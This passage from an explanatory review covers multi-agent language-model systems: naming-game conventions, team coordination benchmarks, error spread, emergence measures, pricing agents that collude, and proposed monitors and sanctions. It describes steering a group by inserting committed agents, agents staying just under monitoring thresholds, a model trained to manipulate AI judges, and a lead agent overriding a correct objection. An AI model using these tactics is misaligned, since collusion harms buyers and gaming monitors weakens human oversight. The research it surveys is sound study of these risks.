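The outcomes were hardly novel, since the experimenters had already listed them. The cockroaches had two shelters and the agents had two letters, and the interventions selected among these options. According to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulations with populations above a critical size follow a deterministic calculation, so the outcome can be predicted without running them. The agents still produce the convention by interacting with one another.

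### Who else can use the lever

A few members can steer a group without its permission or knowledge. Cockroaches treated a scented robot much like another cockroach. Couzin's uninformed animals cannot tell who is leading them. An agent in the naming game sees its partners' letters but not their names, so it cannot tell that some of the mismatches came from an agent that never changes its letter.

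Anyone who can add members can therefore steer the group, whatever their purpose. Flint Ashery and colleagues note that tipping points might help to spread beneficial norms but could also serve social control. Passaro and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only to add some stubborn agents in well-connected places, without tampering with any existing agent or the messages agents exchange. Defences that look for corrupted agents or forbidden content could miss such an attack, since playing the letter M is a legitimate move.

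Larger populations do not seem to offer much protection. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how an agent's choice of opinion depends on how many others already hold it, in groups of 20 to 500. The pull of the majority stayed about the same or grew slightly with group size. This pull can help keep a good convention in place, but also a bad one after the population has tipped.

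Somebody with access to the full record has a better chance of noticing the steering than the members do. While a convention still holds, an ordinary agent that repeatedly fails to match others will usually switch, so a monitor could look for committed agents by finding those that keep failing and never change. The operator could also control who joins, especially in the best-connected positions. Letting every agent meet every other raised the number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention for most of the models that Passaro and colleagues tested, but for Llama 3.1 it made the stronger convention easier to overturn. Making agents less responsive to one another might protect them more generally, but they need that responsiveness to form a convention in the first place.

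## Teams of language-model agents under central and shared coordination

The agents in the naming game only had to match one another. Developers also put language-model agents into teams for work such as writing software or answering customers, and someone has to decide how much the agents may settle among themselves.

A team of language-model agents consists of several copies of one or more models. Each agent has its own instructions and its own record of events, and can usually use tools such as web search. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four arrangements. *Independent* agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together. In a *central* arrangement, a coordinating agent hands out parts of the task and combines the results, and the workers exchange messages only with the coordinator. *Peers* all talk to one another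 until they agree. A *hybrid* has a coordinator but also lets workers talk to each other. Apart from any difference in performance, the central arrangement is easier to audit than a group of peers, according to the survey *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026).

Control can cost a team the benefit of being a team only if there is a benefit, and often there isn't one.

### One agent or several

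Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested a centrally coordinated team of three agents on simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. One agent planned and talked to the customer, a second carried out its orders in the database and could not veto them, and a third advised on company policy. They compared the team with a single agent running the same model. Of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed basic technical checks, the team did worse in 12 and about equally well in one. The average loss was 28 percentage points. With Gemini 3 Flash in the telecom conversations, the success rate was 91.3 per cent for the single agent and 10.7 per cent for the team.

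These results are partly due to how this team worked. The coordinator planned without descriptions of the tools, and only about a quarter of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. The team also had a spending limit, which ended many conversations early. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent and wrote 5.5 times as much text. In a small trial, a coordinator that could see the tool descriptions gave much more accurate orders, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with it.

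Yang and Shi tested a rule from Kim and colleagues that a team helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time and hurts when the agent succeeds more often. In the two combinations where the rule clearly predicted a gain, the team lost 13 and 22 points. The evidence for the threshold was already weak, because the 260 configurations Kim and colleagues derived it from cover only six kinds of task, and the statistical term behind it is no longer significant once they account for this.

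Their results by type of task are more useful. Every arrangement had the same tools and total budget, and most teams had three workers. The table gives each team's success relative to a single agent's.

| Task | Single agent's success | Independent | Central | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
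| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents because one can read the regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft does not divide well, because each step depends on the one before. A single agent looks up the recipe for a stone wall, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centrally coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. The text budget was fixed, so messages about these assignments left the agents less text for planning.

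Whether the task could be divided mattered much more than who coordinated the agents. Averaged over all the tasks, central teams succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time, teams of peers 47.7 per cent and single agents 46.6 per cent. Whether a coordinator or peers work better can also depend on the model. When Kim and colleagues later tried newer models on the web task, peers did better than a central team with Gemini 3 Pro (50 per cent against 44) but worse with Gemini 3 Flash (40 against 48).

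### The same work under both kinds of coordination

*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared central and shared coordination using one model and the same five agents. In the central version, a controller makes a plan, picks workers and reviews their results. In the shared version, whichever agent holds a piece of work decides whether to do it, split it or pass it on. A program can also divide the problem first and send each piece to one version or the other. This gave fifteen settings, from fully central to fully shared, and in five of six tests the most accurate setting was between those extremes.

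Peng and colleagues warn that mixing control and freedom may not explain the intermediate settings' results. Those settings all cut the problem into pieces first, which the two extremes did not. In one of the five tests, the best setting sent every piece to the shared version, and in another it sent nearly every piece to the central one. The next table therefore compares central and shared coordination on problems cut up in the same way, giving the percentage of correct answers when all or nearly all of the work went to one version.

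| Problems | Whole: central | Whole: shared | Small pieces: central | Small pieces: shared | Larger pieces: central | Larger pieces: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 21.7 | 95.3 | 75.0 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 88.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 61.9 | 48.1 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 65.9 | 58.1 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 66.2 | 84.1 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| Graduate-level questions (RBench-T) | 55.8 | 55.4 | 63.3 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 68.3 |
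| Further reasoning problems (SMFR) | 24.3 | 4.2 | 41.1 | 34.4 | 36.5 | 29.5 |

Shared coordination was 74 points ahead on whole puzzles but only 13 points ahead on puzzles split into small pieces, so most of its lead on whole puzzles came from central coordination's difficulty with undivided problems. Shared coordination did better on the puzzles and central coordination did better on the mathematics, regardless of how the program divided the problems. The agents had practised on similar puzzles, which may have helped shared coordination there. With small pieces, shared coordination was ahead on three of the five sets. With larger pieces, central coordination was ahead on four, though by only 0.2 points on the exam questions. Each figure averages three runs, so the smaller gaps could be chance.

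Giving each agent a larger piece of the work also made accuracy vary more from run to run in all six tests. Peng and colleagues suggest that an agent with a larger piece has more choices to make, so small differences in what it writes are more likely to change the answer. If so, dividing the work into small pieces is a way to give agents freedom while limiting the effects of a bad choice.

### Bigger teams and freely chosen roles

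Self-organization appears to work well on long programming projects. In *Agensh* (2026), teams that organized their own cooperation worked on five such projects for six hours each. On average, one agent passed 19.3 per cent of the final tests and 128 agents passed 28.8 per cent. On one project, based on the document converter pandoc, a single agent reached 33.9 per cent and 1,024 agents reached 55.1 per cent. Only time was limited, so larger teams could do far more work in total. Kim and colleagues instead used a fixed budget, under which adding agents beyond three or four left each with too little text to reason well. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in teams building web applications, each agent used the least text when there were about eight agents, and more in larger teams.

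Teams with complete freedom did badly in the largest direct comparison. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) ran 25,000 tasks with teams of 4 to 256 agents. The best teams worked in a fixed order but let each agent choose its own role. They scored 14 per cent higher than centrally coordinated teams and 44 per cent higher than teams whose agents decided everything themselves. With weaker models, however, a rigid structure did better than autonomy.

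Eight of Dochkina's agents came up with 5,006 different roles. Nobody could have listed these beforehand, which is some evidence of novelty, though a new name for a role need not mean a new kind of work. Some of the agents also declined to contribute when they had nothing to add, and some teams formed hierarchies without being told to. *Avalon-M1* (2026) likewise describes teams that settled on sending private messages through a few hubs while reading one another's public messages widely. Central coordination emerged within these teams, so having a coordinator doesn't prove that somebody imposed control from outside.

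### How errors spread

The usual argument for a coordinator is that it catches mistakes before they spread. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams, 7.8-fold among peers and 4.4-fold under a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not counts of mistakes. Independent teams failed 63.0 per cent of their tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's 53.4 per cent. Central teams failed 53.7 per cent and peers 52.3 per cent. After allowing for other differences between the teams, Kim and colleagues found no significant overall effect of error growth on success.

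The independent teams also had no way to correct errors, because the program that joined their answers did not compare them. Contradictions appeared in 16.8 per cent of the independent teams' work, 11.5 per cent of the peer teams' and 9.1 per cent of the central teams'. So checking helps, and peers can do much of it without a coordinator.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a condition for when an error will start to spread through a team:

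$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta.$$

$\beta$ measures how readily an agent adopts another's error, and $\delta$ measures how quickly errors disappear. The matrix $A$ records who receives messages from whom, and its largest eigenvalue, $\rho(A)$, measures how strongly the network spreads errors. $\rho(A)$ is 9 for ten peers who all talk to one another, but only 3 for a coordinator with nine workers. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.5, an error grows among the peers, because $\beta\rho(A)$ is 0.9 and exceeds $\delta$, but dies out in the central team, where $\beta\rho(A)$ is 0.3.

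This favours the coordinator as long as every agent is equally likely to adopt an error. But the coordinator can reach every worker with a single message. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a coordinator can contain an error by checking the workers' results against independent evidence, or spread one to all of them by sending out a false premise. *DynaHMRC* (2026) describes a team of robots in which a central planner misjudged the team's progress and every robot stood idle.

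A coordinator can also suppress a correction. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) recounts an exercise in which the lead agent isolated the wrong computer after a security breach. Another agent identified the right one and objected, but the lead replied that it could not authorize a change, and the wrong computer stayed in the final record. *OrchestraBench* (2026) cites a test on difficult science questions in which at least one agent was right 95.5 per cent of the time, but the coordinated answer was right only 87.4 per cent of the time. Because the questions are multiple choice, some of that gap comes from lucky guesses, which a coordinator has no sure way to identify.

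Teams can avoid depending on one agent by coordinating through a shared store of messages. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), no agent assigns jobs or waits for another. Seven working agents scored 19.4 per cent on a web-search test, and adding an eighth that failed at every step left the score unchanged. But the eighth agent published nothing, so the test does not cover an agent that fills the store with plausible mistakes.

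### Scores do not measure emergence

These success rates don't measure whether anything emerged. In financial analysis, independent agents that exchanged no messages still gained 57 per cent, about seven tenths of the central team's gain, so most of that gain didn't require interaction. The central team's workers had no contact with each other either. A coordinator can therefore raise the score while leaving the workers little to decide among themselves.

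Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want researchers to stop inferring emergence from performance. They propose to call a team's behaviour emergent only if its members together carry information about the outcome that none of them carries alone. For two agents $X_1$ and $X_2$ and an outcome $Y$, they divide the information into four parts:

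$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}.$$

*Redundant* information (Red) is available from either agent, *unique* information (Un) from only one of them, and *synergistic* information (Syn) only from both together. Suppose each agent guesses high or low at random, and the outcome depends on whether their guesses match. One guess reveals nothing about the outcome, but the two together determine it, so they carry one bit of synergy. If the agents always made the same random guess and the outcome followed it, they would carry one bit of redundancy and no synergy. The measure can distinguish agents who complement each other from those who are merely alike. It still depends on choices the theory does not settle, such as what counts as the outcome and how to calculate redundancy.

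Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had already applied it to a guessing game. Each of ten agents names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

If ten agents' guesses must sum to 83 and everyone guesses 8, the sum is 80, too low. If everyone then moves to 9, the sum is 90, too high, and identical agents will go back and forth forever. To succeed, they have to make different guesses, for example with three agents at 9 and seven at 8.

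A coordinator could try the middle of the remaining range of sums each round and tell every agent what to guess. There are 501 possible sums, so the team would always win within nine rounds. But the agents would have no local choice, and nothing would emerge from their interaction.

### Does the instruction produce the emergence?

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had only the rules of the game and advice to search by halving the range. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third, the prompt gave the agents personas and also told them to think about what the others might guess. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group.

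The results don't clearly show that the instruction to think about others produces the emergence. Riedl measured how much synergy pairs of agents had about their own next guesses, and compared it with the same data after shuffling. Synergy was significant in 37 per cent of the plain groups, 44 per cent of those with personas, and only 18 per cent of those that also had the instruction. By this measure, emergence occurred without the instruction and was less common with it.

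The instruction in the third condition did increase the information that three agents' guesses contained about the group's next error, which was practically none in the other two conditions. But three agents predicted the error no better than the best pair among them. Riedl interprets this as alignment with the group's common feedback, which is closer to redundancy than to synergy. Agents in the third condition also differed more consistently from one another, with some regularly guessing higher than others.

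A stricter analysis supports Riedl's reading better. It sorts the guesses more finely and subtracts what agents would do if each halved the range on its own. Under this analysis, only the groups given the instruction still showed synergy. The answer depends on the baseline, and the stricter baseline is arguably more relevant because it removes patterns that can arise without coordination.

Riedl used feedforward control, instructing agents in the prompt to consider whether others were guessing high or low and to "complement the group". Complementary behaviour was therefore part of their rules, but the prompt did not specify which agent should guess high. The agents settled that themselves, so the particular division of roles can still count as emergent.

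It did not make the GPT-4.1 groups significantly more successful. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. For other models, with 100 groups in each condition, the proportion of groups that found the target was as follows:

| Model | Rules only | With personas | With personas and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
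| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas helped all four, and adding the instruction then lowered success in three of them. It didn't seem to matter which personas the agents had, which suggests that personas helped by giving identical agents a reason to behave differently from one another. Riedl did not test the instruction without personas.

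Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, often got stuck. Its agents noticed that 8 was too low and 9 too high, tried to work out what the others were doing, and kept reconsidering without choosing a number. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

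## Rules for AI agents that collude in markets, and for larger populations

Riedl's agents could win only by coordinating. Sellers in a market can also gain by coordinating, but their customers then pay higher prices. *Collusion* usually means secret cooperation between firms at other people's expense, such as an agreement to keep prices high. AI agents can keep prices high without any agreement. If nobody told them to, the high prices are an unwanted emergent pattern, like the cluster of hens.

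### High prices without an agreement

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that its competitor was a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

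Prices settled above the competitive level, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. With one version of the instructions, the firms' combined profit came close to what a monopolist owning both would have earned. Another version, which reminded the agents that a lower price usually sells more, led to lower prices, but they were still above the competitive level.

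The agents set high prices partly to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's price by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's mark-up. The effect is modest, so there were probably other causes too.

The August 2026 version of the paper reports the same pattern with a better model, GPT-5.2. Simpler pricing programs may already have colluded in a real market. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes German petrol stations that adopted adaptive pricing programs from 2017. Margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors.

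### Dividing a market

Firms can also collude by sharing out products. In a *Cournot* market, named after a nineteenth-century French economist, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) put language models in charge of two such firms selling two products, A and B. The price of each product was

$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2},$$

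where $Q$ is the amount of that product that the two firms sell together. Suppose that firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while firm 2 has the opposite costs. Each can make up to 100 units a round.

If the other firm sells $q$ units of a product, a firm with a cost of 40 earns most by selling $60 - q/2$ units, and a firm with a cost of 50 by selling $50 - q/2$. Both firms are doing this when the cheaper producer sells 46.7 units and the other sells 26.7. The table compares this competitive outcome with one in which each firm sells only the product it makes more cheaply, and with what happens if firm 1 then starts selling B as well.

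| | Firms compete | Firms divide the market | Firm 1 breaks the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of A (firm 1, firm 2) | 46.7, 26.7 | 60, 0 | 60, 0 |
| Units of B (firm 1, firm 2) | 26.7, 46.7 | 0, 60 | 20, 60 |
| Price of A | 63.3 | 70 | 70 |
| Price of B | 63.3 | 70 | 60 |
| Profit of firm 1 | 1,444 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Profit of firm 2 | 1,444 | 1,800 | 1,200 |

Breaking the division earns firm 1 an extra 200 for one round. If firm 2 responds by selling A and both go back to competing, firm 1 loses 356 in every later round. Two firms that look ahead can therefore keep to the division without discussing it. In the 2024 experiment, the agents divided the market in all ten runs reported for costs like these.

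### Three sets of rules

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, repeated the experiment with newer models and tested whether rules could prevent the division. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each playing against a copy of itself and against each of the others. This made six pairings, with 15 runs of each under three conditions:

1. *No rules.* The agents had only the instruction to maximize long-run profit.
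2. *A written prohibition.* The prompt also banned collusion, market division and holding back output. It warned that somebody might monitor the firms, but nothing happened to a firm that disobeyed.
3. *Public rules with monitoring and sanctions.* A program monitored the market and penalized firms according to a published list of steps.

The third condition is an observer/controller for a market. The observer is a program with fixed thresholds, not a language model. It measures how much each firm specializes and how concentrated each product's sales are, and checks for suspiciously similar changes in output. A firm that sets off the alarm gets a warning first. If the problem continues, the controller fines the firm 35 per cent of its profit for the round, then 75 per cent, then 100 per cent, and as a last resort suspends it from the market. A firm that spreads its production again can earn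 credits that reduce its fines. Each agent's prompt shows the status of both firms, and the controller can take only the steps on the published list.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that the rules should deter a firm interested only in profit if

$$pS \ge \pi_C - \pi_N,$$

where $\pi_C$ is the profit per round from colluding, $\pi_N$ the profit from competing, $S$ the cost of the sanction and $p$ the probability of incurring it. In the example, collusion is worth an extra 356 a round, and a fine of 35 per cent on a profit of 1,800 costs 630. If $p$ is the chance of a fine in any one round, it has to be at least 356/630, or about 56 per cent. With a fine of 100 per cent, a chance of 20 per cent is enough.

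The researchers graded each run by comparing it with the competitive outcome. They measured concentration as the sum of the firms' squared market shares. In the example it is 0.54 under competition and 1 when one firm sells everything, an increase of 86 per cent. An increase of more than 80 per cent counts as severe collusion, as does a sufficiently large increase in specialization. The table gives the percentage of runs at each grade.

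| Collusion | No rules | Written prohibition | Public rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 11.1 | 11.1 | 47.8 |
| Moderate | 17.8 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| Strong | 21.1 | 24.4 | 18.9 |
| Severe | 50.0 | 44.4 | 5.6 |

The written prohibition made little difference. Severe collusion occurred in 40 of 90 runs with the prohibition, compared with 45 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the prohibition than without it. The public rules reduced the average collusion grade in all six pairings, though every run showed some signs of collusion.

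Sanctions probably contributed, but the experiment does not isolate their effect. The notices in the third condition also advised firms under review to "diversify across commodities". Diversifying would improve their grade even if no fine followed. A fourth condition, with the notices but no fines, would have helped separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice.

The threat of sanctions was not enough by itself, and the controller intervened a lot for an observer/controller. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, suspended firms 12 times, and took no action in only 9 of the 90 runs.

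### Whether the firms could still compete

The controller never changed an agent's chosen output, except by suspending the firm, so in that sense the agents kept their local choice. Ay and colleagues' test is hard to apply here because changing a language model's environment can't be clearly separated from changing how it decides. Fines belong to an agent's surroundings, but the agent learns about them through its prompt, which also contains its instructions.

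The limits leave room for ordinary competition, at least in the example. A fined firm can regain good standing only while concentration is at or below 0.65, which allows one firm up to 77 per cent of a product's sales. Under ordinary competition, the cheaper producer has 64 per cent, which is within that limit.

But a fixed limit would not suit every market. Suppose firm 2's cost of making A were 70 a unit instead of 50. Firm 1 would then sell 60 units at a price of 70, and firm 2 could not sell any at a profit. Concentration would be 1 even though firm 1 had only competed, and if firm 1 were fined, it could regain its standing only by giving up sales it had won fairly.

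A more serious problem with using market shares to measure collusion is that buyers care about prices, which shares don't reliably reflect. In the 2024 experiment, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do this, 85 units of each product reach the market and the price is 57.5, below the competitive price of 63.3. The 2026 grading would count this as severe collusion, even though buyers are better off. If both firms instead cut their output of both products by 18 per cent from the competitive level, the price rises to 70, as it does when they divide the market, but their shares don't change. The observer might notice the simultaneous cuts, but the grade would show no collusion.

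The main results cover market shares and profits, not prices. The firms' total profit was 16 per cent lower under the public rules than with no rules, partly because of fines. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the rules changed how the agents divided the market, but weaker evidence that they protected buyers. Richter's controller had a similar problem, since it dispersed clusters of hens but sometimes killed more of them.

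The agents had little room to do anything new, because they could only choose two quantities. Agents in a wider economy could invent products, tools or forms of cooperation, and rules for them would have to allow for outcomes the rule-makers had not imagined.

### Limits for whole populations

Hammond and colleagues consider populations in which many people and companies run agents that learn from one another. They want people to monitor the whole population as well as test each agent alone. The monitors would watch prices and other signs of collusion, and look for abilities or goals that a group has but its members lack. They would also keep maps of which systems depend on which models and data, to see where one failure might cause many others.

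On 6 May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Fast trading programs made the fall worse, and a temporary halt in trading followed. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses for AI agents in safety-critical areas, or make the agents return to earlier strategies, whenever the system's behaviour crosses a threshold. Regulators might also limit how many agents interact or how often they learn.

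Hammond and colleagues do not say where the thresholds should be. An exchange can pick a percentage for share prices, but nobody yet has a practical measure for the emergence of collective goals. Hammond and colleagues call this danger somewhat speculative. They also point out that regulators may have trouble restricting open-source agents after release, and that a population of agents can span many countries with different laws.

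Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) might first appear as a "patchwork" of specialized agents that can do together what none can do alone. By AGI they mean a system that can do any task people routinely do. Since no developer would have built the patchwork on purpose, it might arrive without anyone noticing.

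One proposal is to confine such agents to a market with controlled connections to the outside world. Automatic monitors would track how often agents trade with one another, how much computing power one group holds, how fast agents create new tools and new agents, and whether success on test problems suddenly jumps. They would also search the network of contacts between agents for a tightly connected group that was becoming a lasting "intelligence core".

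Crossing a threshold would first prompt the market's software to raise the cost of transactions or slow down particular agents. In an emergency, it could pause all non-essential activity. Human overseers from several independent bodies would then investigate, and the market would return to full operation once they had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Outside the market, courts would assign liability and insurers would charge more for riskier agents.

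This is a corridor in the sense of organic computing. But Tomašev and colleagues give no numbers for its edges either, and they don't test the proposal in an experiment. The proposal also has no formal guarantee like the one for the production cell, because nobody can write down all the acceptable states of an economy.

One proposed measurement is the rate at which agents invent tools. This rate is a fair proxy for how much is happening that nobody listed in advance, so a threshold on it would limit the speed of novelty without ruling out any particular invention. A pause at the threshold would give people time to look at what the agents had made. But a burst of useful inventions would trigger the pause just as a dangerous one would. How much novelty survived would depend on how quickly overseers could tell useful inventions from dangerous ones, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that the volume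 of activity could overwhelm human checks.

Whoever runs the market's central software is another source of risk, because they can pause, fine or exclude anyone in the market. If a company, a government or the agents themselves took control of that software, they could switch the safeguards off or use them against other participants. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this tension but do not resolve it.

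### An open platform that had to check who was an agent

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, shows how much must be in place before anyone can enforce such limits. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1.3 million posts, 6.7 million comments and more than 120,000 agent profiles collected from the platform by 9 March. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million autonomous agents, but Roytburg (2026) disputed that description in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*.

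People were supposed to watch Moltbook without posting, but some posed as agents, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. At first the site could not check whether a poster was an AI agent. After a security breach at the start of February, every agent had to authenticate again. According to Wikipedia's *Moltbook* article, the site also introduced a reverse CAPTCHA that month, a test meant to let programs in and keep people out.

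Under these limits, a poster had to pass a new test to enter. It is unclear how many people the test kept out. The test also could not show whether an agent had written a post on its own initiative or because its owner had told it to, and it did not limit what agents did to one another once inside.

A platform that cannot identify its members can enforce few other rules. For example, a fine deters an agent only if the agent cannot return under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent a permanent cryptographic identity, tied to a legally responsible owner, before it could enter their market. These identities would also make it harder for one person to secretly add many agents, which matters because a committed minority can change the behavior of a whole group.

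### Agents that adapt to the measure

Some arrangements of hens could make Richter's index misleading. Unlike the hens, an agent that loses money whenever an index rises has a reason to look for arrangements that keep the index low.

The main difference between AI agents and the robots, cars and simulated animals of the engineered cases is that a language-model agent can read the rules, work out what the overseer measures and change its behaviour accordingly. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues admit that their own thresholds have this weakness. Their experiment used the same measures to trigger fines and to grade the results, so an agent that had learned only to satisfy the measures would have looked like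 one that had stopped colluding.

There is some evidence that models treat different overseers differently. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on documents about manipulating AI judges, then asked it to write film reviews that would get a high score. It tried to manipulate the judge in 4 per cent of cases when told the judge was an AI, and never when told the judge was a person. Because of the training, this result shows that such behaviour is possible but doesn't estimate how often it occurs.

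The tent map's controller succeeds even against an adversary that adapts, but it directly measures the quantity that has to stay in bounds, and its designer knows how large a disturbance can be. The market's overseer lacks both advantages, because it measures market shares as a proxy for harm to buyers, and nobody knows the limit of what a population of capable agents might try.

Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers secret and vary them, as financial auditors do, whereas Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publish theirs. An agent must know what a rule requires to follow it and recover from a fine, but the more exactly it knows the threshold, the more easily it can meet it without serving the rule's purpose. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the prohibitions and penalties but not the timing or details of the checks, though agents that keep notes could still learn something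 about the checks from every fine.

### The comparison with human institutions

A defender of such rules can reply that human institutions have always had this problem. Companies read competition law, hire lawyers and adapt to whatever the authorities measure, yet nobody concludes that markets can't be controlled. Authorities revise their rules, audit firms, reward cartel members who confess, and redesign markets to make collusion harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a survey by Idowu and colleagues (2026) that matches each of these methods to a possible version for AI agents. It is difficult to blame any one agent for what a group has done, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that the law already holds a company responsible as a single body.

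This is a good answer to anyone who demands a guarantee, since no competition authority can offer one. But the authorities' methods only partly carry over to AI agents. Agents can act much faster than investigators, and an owner can copy or delete them. Human cartels usually leave evidence of an agreement, whereas the agents in these experiments never made one, and existing law may not cover what they did. A fine also works on an agent only because somebody instructed it to care about profit, which is a reason to penalize owners. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department took the same position when he said "'The model did it' is not compliance" in a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote.

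Owners acting in good faith may not know what their agents are doing, and asking the model may falsely reassure them. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not, although a model of the same generation had priced above the competitive level in their experiment.

Overseers of AI agents can run a test that is impossible with the managers of a human firm. They can return an agent to an earlier decision, change one thought and see whether it still raises the price. Fish and colleagues did this thousands of times with their agents. An authority with access to a firm's pricing agent could run the same kind of test, even before the agent sets any real prices, by using a copy of the market.
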